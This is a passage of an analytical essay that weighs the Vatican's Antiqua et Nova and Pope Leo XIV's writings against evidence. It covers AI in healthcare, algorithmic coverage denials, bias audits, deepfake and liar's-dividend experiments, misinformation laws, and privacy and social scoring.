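Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies for the *British Medical Bulletin* in 2025, and in 13 of them raters judged chatbots' replies more empathetic than those of health professionals. The average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale. The studies compared written text, and the raters were often not the patients who had asked the questions.

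These ratings do not bear on the claim that AI lacks empathy, but they undermine the assumption that patients will notice something missing. They also do not test the prediction about loneliness, because a patient who is pleased by a kind answer to one question might still feel abandoned after six months of talking only to software. Part of the gap may come from doctors' lack of time, since a chatbot can write three warm paragraphs while a tired doctor writes two lines between appointments.

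If time is the problem, AI could help by taking over other work. Lång and colleagues estimate that the 44% cut in readings would save about 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, and radiologists could spend some of it with women who have just learned that they need more tests. Most women never meet the person who reads their scan, so using AI at that stage takes little from the relationship between doctor and patient. But a hospital could just as well employ fewer radiologists. Paragraph 72 depends on which of these would happen, and the trial does not show that.

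### Rationing by algorithm

*Antiqua et Nova* rejects the use of AI to decide who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency" (75), which it calls an especially bad case of the technocratic paradigm. The word "predominantly" is important because every health system has to consider costs, and money spent on an unnecessary hospital stay is not available for another patient. The document objects when cost becomes the main test and the frailest people are worse off as a result.

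A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns almost exactly this. In November 2023, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older people. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to override doctors and wrongly refuse care after a hospital stay. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. A company spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*, says that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the plan's terms.

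No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, that members paid too much for plans that lacked the claims review they had been promised. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the lawyers have until 31 December 2026 to seek permission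 to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

If STAT's report about the 1% target is accurate, the company could have had a human sign every refusal and still have left the decision to the program, because an employee with almost no room to disagree exercises no meaningful judgment. The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, declined to recall most of the women whose scans the software had rated highest risk. How often staff overrule a system, and whether they are penalized for it, is a better test of whether paragraph 74 is being followed than whether a human signed the form. Sánchez suggests that hospitals consider tracking such disagreements as a safety measure, and regulators could ask insurers for the same figures.

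Paragraph 75 also warns that biased systems can multiply injustice, and the evidence for this is strong. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Its designers had used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs accurately, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. The audit also offers some hope, because the designers could correct much of the injustice by choosing a different target.

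### Who gets the benefit

Antiqua et Nova warns of a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people use AI for prevention and personalized advice while others struggle to get basic care (76). Whether this happens seems to depend more on who pays than on the technology. Sweden's national programme, for example, invites all women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, so AI that improves the reading of scans can help poor women as well as rich ones. The same software in a private clinic would benefit only those who could afford the visit.

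Poorer countries may also get tools that nobody has tested on their patients. Health systems in Latin America usually import AI tools without evaluating them locally. Sánchez, who works in Ecuador, searched for studies comparing doctors with and without AI and found none from the region that met his criteria. His search did not cover hospital reports or theses, so some evidence may exist. Still, a hospital in Quito can't assume that results from Malmö will hold for its own patients, equipment and staff.

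Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in November 2025 in his *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025) in a congress on AI and medicine in Rome. He kept the emphasis on relationships, writing that technology must never detract from the bond between patient and carer and that medicine can never be reduced to solving a problem. He did not repeat the ban on delegating treatment decisions, but he quoted paragraph 71 on the guardians of human life and extended that duty to the people responsible for the use of AI in medicine. This addition is useful because it covers the executives who buy a sepsis program or set a target for rehabilitation stays. Leo also pointed to the "vast economic interests" in medicine and technology, and asked health workers and politicians to cooperate across borders.

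His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* returns to unequal access (161) and discusses the extraction of health data (178), which the dicasteries leave out of their section on medicine. The two problems are connected because a country whose patients supply data for developing medical software may not be able to afford the product. The software in the Swedish trial was developed with more than 200,000 breast examinations from more than ten countries. A health ministry could bargain for cheaper access before it shares such scans, when it has the most to offer.

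## False content, surveillance and the loss of trust

Antiqua et Nova devotes only five paragraphs to misinformation. It first says that AI can help people look for the truth by explaining difficult ideas or pointing them to good sources (85). But AI can also mislead by accident (86), and people can use it to deceive and injure others (87). Eventually, there may be so much fake content that people question everything and groups construct their own "facts" (88). The earlier claims are easy to document, but the evidence for the last, a prediction about whole societies, is much thinner.

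False content can do serious harm even when it is unintended. In *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*, Meese and Tan (2026) describe a defamation claim that Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, brought against Meta after its chatbot produced false statements about him, including that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meta settled. Paragraph 86 of *Antiqua et Nova* asks everyone who makes or uses AI to be committed to accuracy, so the dicasteries would not consider good intentions enough either.

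The rule against misrepresenting AI as a person also covers deliberate fakes, and the dicasteries call breaking it to commit fraud a "grave ethical violation" (62). In one such case, a political consultant used robocalls imitating President Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. American regulators fined the consultant $6 million in September 2024. They also decided that a 1991 law on telephone calls covers AI-generated voices.

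Some deepfakes do harm without deceiving anyone. When a boy makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, she suffers even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and labelling it "AI-generated" does not help her. The dicasteries seem to have such cases in mind when they say that the images may be artificial but the damage is real (87). Other deepfakes are fairly harmless. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most political deepfakes in a Purdue University database were not meant to mislead. Many were satire, and many others were meant to make a candidate look good.

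### What a known fake still does

People who recognize a deepfake may still think worse of the person in it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some saw a genuine political speech, while others saw a fake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathized with the Capitol rioters, or in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, especially among previous supporters. Fact-checks made viewers more sceptical of the video but did not repair the politician's reputation.

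The damage had mostly faded within a week, and the fakes did not change viewers' wider political beliefs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 2021 experiment used voice actors and slightly faulty video, and today's fakes are more convincing.

Labels are the most popular remedy, but they only partly work. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake confession in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two of them a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe, and in the third a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Of the viewers who were first warned that this particular video was a deepfake, 47% to 56% still judged the person guilty based on the video, compared with about 87% of those who got no warning. Even among people who said they believed the video was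 fake, roughly half relied on it.

The warning helped a lot, but a large problem remained. Its size is uncertain because the characters were fictional, and some viewers may have treated the confession as part of the story.

PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports a similar result for written arguments about policy. In that study, 92% of participants believed the label stating who or what had written the message, but the label made no difference to how persuasive they found it. This is less worrying than it seems, because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, unlike a fabricated confession, which provides no evidence.

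### Whether people stop believing anything

The dicasteries predict that as deepfakes make people question everything, polarization and conflict "will only grow" (88). One reason to fear this is the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal over a politician's offensive remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation, while others saw no response. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

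Lying in response to written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations with the first version and 0.21 with the second, and even supporters of the other party became slightly less negative. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Lying in response to video failed to raise support in three of four tests.

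It is less clear from the results whether AI is to blame. In a separate comparison, politicians who called a story misinformation did not gain significantly more support than those who simply denied it, so they may be getting a benefit that liars have always had. Claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologizes confirms that the journalists were right. But Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, before convincing AI video was cheap and common, so video evidence may now be less effective against false claims of misinformation.

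Clark and Lewandowsky give some reason to think so. In their second experiment, they falsely told some viewers that a real video was a deepfake, and the share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the third experiment, the drop was small and could easily have been due to chance. A false label that seems to come from a platform may also be more persuasive than a politician's own excuse.

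The best evidence on trust in general comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, each reader was assigned at random to one of two quizzes. In one, readers tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and in the other, they tried to identify where real pictures had been taken. Only 28% of answers to the AI quiz were correct. Taking it raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and platforms, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, by 0.05. In the 2025 version of the paper (Campante and colleagues, 2025), the fall in trust is 0.1, which is still small.

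Yet these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months slightly more of them were still subscribers. Campante and colleagues suggest that when everything becomes less reliable, a source that can check facts becomes more valuable even to people who trust it a little less. This explanation is plausible and runs against the prediction in paragraph 88. But most of the participants already paid for a serious newspaper, and someone who gets all their news from strangers' videos has no such source to turn to.

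Warnings about fake content may cause some of the damage that the dicasteries fear. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched videos explaining how people can use generative AI to create political disinformation or art. They became more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder that deepfakes exist weakened the effect of a real video, and they advise against such reminders. Paragraph 89 asks people to verify what they share, which is better advice than telling them to be suspicious, because people who check a story may find reason to believe it.

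Evidence from the war in Sudan suggests that the dicasteries may also have cause and effect partly reversed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines responses to a fake recording, posted on Twitter in March 2024, in which the army chief Abdel Fattah al-Burhan appears to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. People mostly distrusted the post because it clashed with their politics. Distrust of the source accounted for 37% of the coded responses and suspicion of AI for only 10.3%. Some people accepted the recording as real but rejected the story that came with it. These groups already had their own "facts" and used them to judge the fake.

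These findings don't rule out a slow loss of trust over many years, which no short experiment could detect, but they do mean that "will only grow" in paragraph 88 should be "may grow".

### The pope's own face and voice

People began faking Pope Leo XIV almost as soon as he was elected. In May 2025 a video circulated in which he appeared to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. The Vatican's news service said it was fake. If the experiments are a guide, the denial will have persuaded many viewers without completely removing the impression the video left. Traoré's admirers would have been the most reluctant to give up that impression.

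The liar's dividend applies here too, since a government embarrassed by something Leo really said could call the recording a fake. But the Vatican publishes his speeches, so a journalist can check within minutes. Few victims have an official archive of what they have said. A teenager accused over a fake recording doesn't, so the duties of platforms and lawmakers are more important for her than for a pope.

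Leo has also described refusing to allow an AI version of himself that would have given online audiences to anyone who logged on. The ban in paragraph 62 doesn't fully explain that refusal, because the site could have told every visitor that the "pope" was a machine. A better reason appears in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the 2026 World Day of Social Communications. There he calls faces and voices sacred, because through them a person meets others and reflects God's love. He worries that simulations intrude on human relationships as well as on information, and an honest label would settle only the worry about information. A reader who doesn't share his theology could still object to running a copy of a person without that person's consent.

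The message, dated 24 January 2026, also assigns to particular groups the duties that the dicasteries had mostly given to everyone. Platforms should not let profit alone guide them, developers should be open about how they design and moderate their models, and news organizations should clearly mark content that AI has generated or altered. Leo asks lawmakers to curb misleading content and to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. He adds that individuals should learn to protect their own photographs and recordings, besides learning the critical thinking that the dicasteries want schools to teach.

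Leo XIV also blames social media algorithms for polarization, because they reward quick emotion and sort people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage". This explanation fits the Sudanese case better than the account in paragraph 88. If people are already split into hostile groups, removing every deepfake would leave them divided.

### Who decides what is false

The dicasteries want "careful regulation" of misinformation (88), but someone has to decide what counts as false, and a rule that seems safe under one government may let another treat its critics' claims as false. Meese and Tan report that more than half the world's countries now have laws against false or malicious information online. In 2017 Germany ordered large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours. Russia followed with amendments that let a state agency judge whether important news was false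 and make news aggregators stop spreading it.

Leo replies in his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that truthful information does not come from centralized control (132–138). This important addition makes it harder to misread "careful regulation" in *Antiqua et Nova* as a call for such control. Lawmakers must still work out what they may do. The safest laws seem to be those that an official can apply without judging whether a political claim is true. For example, a court can usually settle, as a question of fact, whether a woman agreed to the use of her face or whether a machine produced a voice.

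The main deepfake laws in the United States and the European Union are largely of this kind. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not set a general labelling requirement, but California passed a law in 2024 that requires clear disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. Legislators later moved its start date to August 2026.

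The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. The duty matches the ban on misrepresentation in paragraph 62 quite closely. The experiments suggest that disclosure will reduce the influence of fakes without ending it, and it offers little to the victim of a sexual deepfake, who needs the image taken down.

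The objection applies more closely to another European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to public debate. Meese and Tan cite the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who denies that the EU wanted to be a "Ministry of Truth". They add that the law can still affect content that is harmful but legal. Platforms may remove more than the law requires to avoid fines, so regulators should publish what they ask for and let users appeal.

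### Data about people who can change

Antiqua et Nova discusses privacy alongside false content because personal data, like a false image, can give someone power over a person. It describes data as an expression of people's relational nature (90). The messages on a phone, for example, can record friendships, a sister's divorce or a talk with a priest. The document connects privacy with religious freedom because privacy protects the inner life that guides how people speak, choose and worship, and because a state can use surveillance to control believers.

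If data is relational, as this account holds, one person's consent cannot cover everyone the data describes, though the dicasteries do not draw this conclusion. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge to target advertising. Many of those users had never opened the app that collected the data, but a friend had. The US Federal Trade Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their information. Better privacy settings would help, but users cannot change their friends' settings.

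AI makes this worse because it can infer a lot from very little (92). A few posts about a bus route, a night shift and a sore back may be enough to guess where someone lives and what job they do, even if they never meant to reveal either. A face alone may be enough. The company Clearview AI collected facial images from the internet, built profiles from them and supplied them to customers including law enforcement. People in Illinois sued under the state's biometric privacy law, and the parties settled. The court saw some merit in the concern that face recognition misidentifies Black people more often than white people, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

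Paragraph 93 calls surveillance unjustifiable if its aim is to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many. A secret police force plainly fails this test. The test is harder to apply to Clearview's customers, who could say they only want to catch criminals. The paragraph's call for regulators, transparency and public accountability helps with such cases, but the dicasteries' general rule that means must be good as well as ends is more useful. Building a face index of people who never agreed to it is hard to defend as a means, however good the end.

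The dicasteries are most original on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history to decide how to treat them (94). Quoting Francis, they object that the data may carry society's prejudices, and that a person's past should not deny them "the opportunity to change, grow, and contribute to society". The second objection would hold even if every record were accurate and every prediction fair. A man who stole at nineteen may be more likely than average to steal at thirty, but a system that never lets him show he has changed is unmerciful.

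The EU's AI Act has banned some social scoring since February 2025. It forbids systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city could not refuse someone a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines. A bank may still refuse a loan because of earlier unpaid loans, since the setting is the same and the response may be proportionate.

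The dicasteries' concern is wider than the EU's, because it also covers the bank, but they ask for less. They quote Francis asking for caution about delegating such judgments to algorithms, whereas the EU prohibits certain systems. Their reasoning would also support a rule that old records should expire, as debts and minor convictions already do in many countries. It wouldn't require a school to ignore a conviction for child abuse when hiring a teacher, because someone can have a chance to change without being eligible for every job.

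In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo shifts the emphasis from private life to power over data (108, 171), as he does with health data. The shift is persuasive because privacy rules protect one person at a time, while a company or government that holds records on millions can infer how a person is likely to behave from the records of people like her. It can then set her insurance premium or choose which political message she sees, even if she has guarded her own data carefully.
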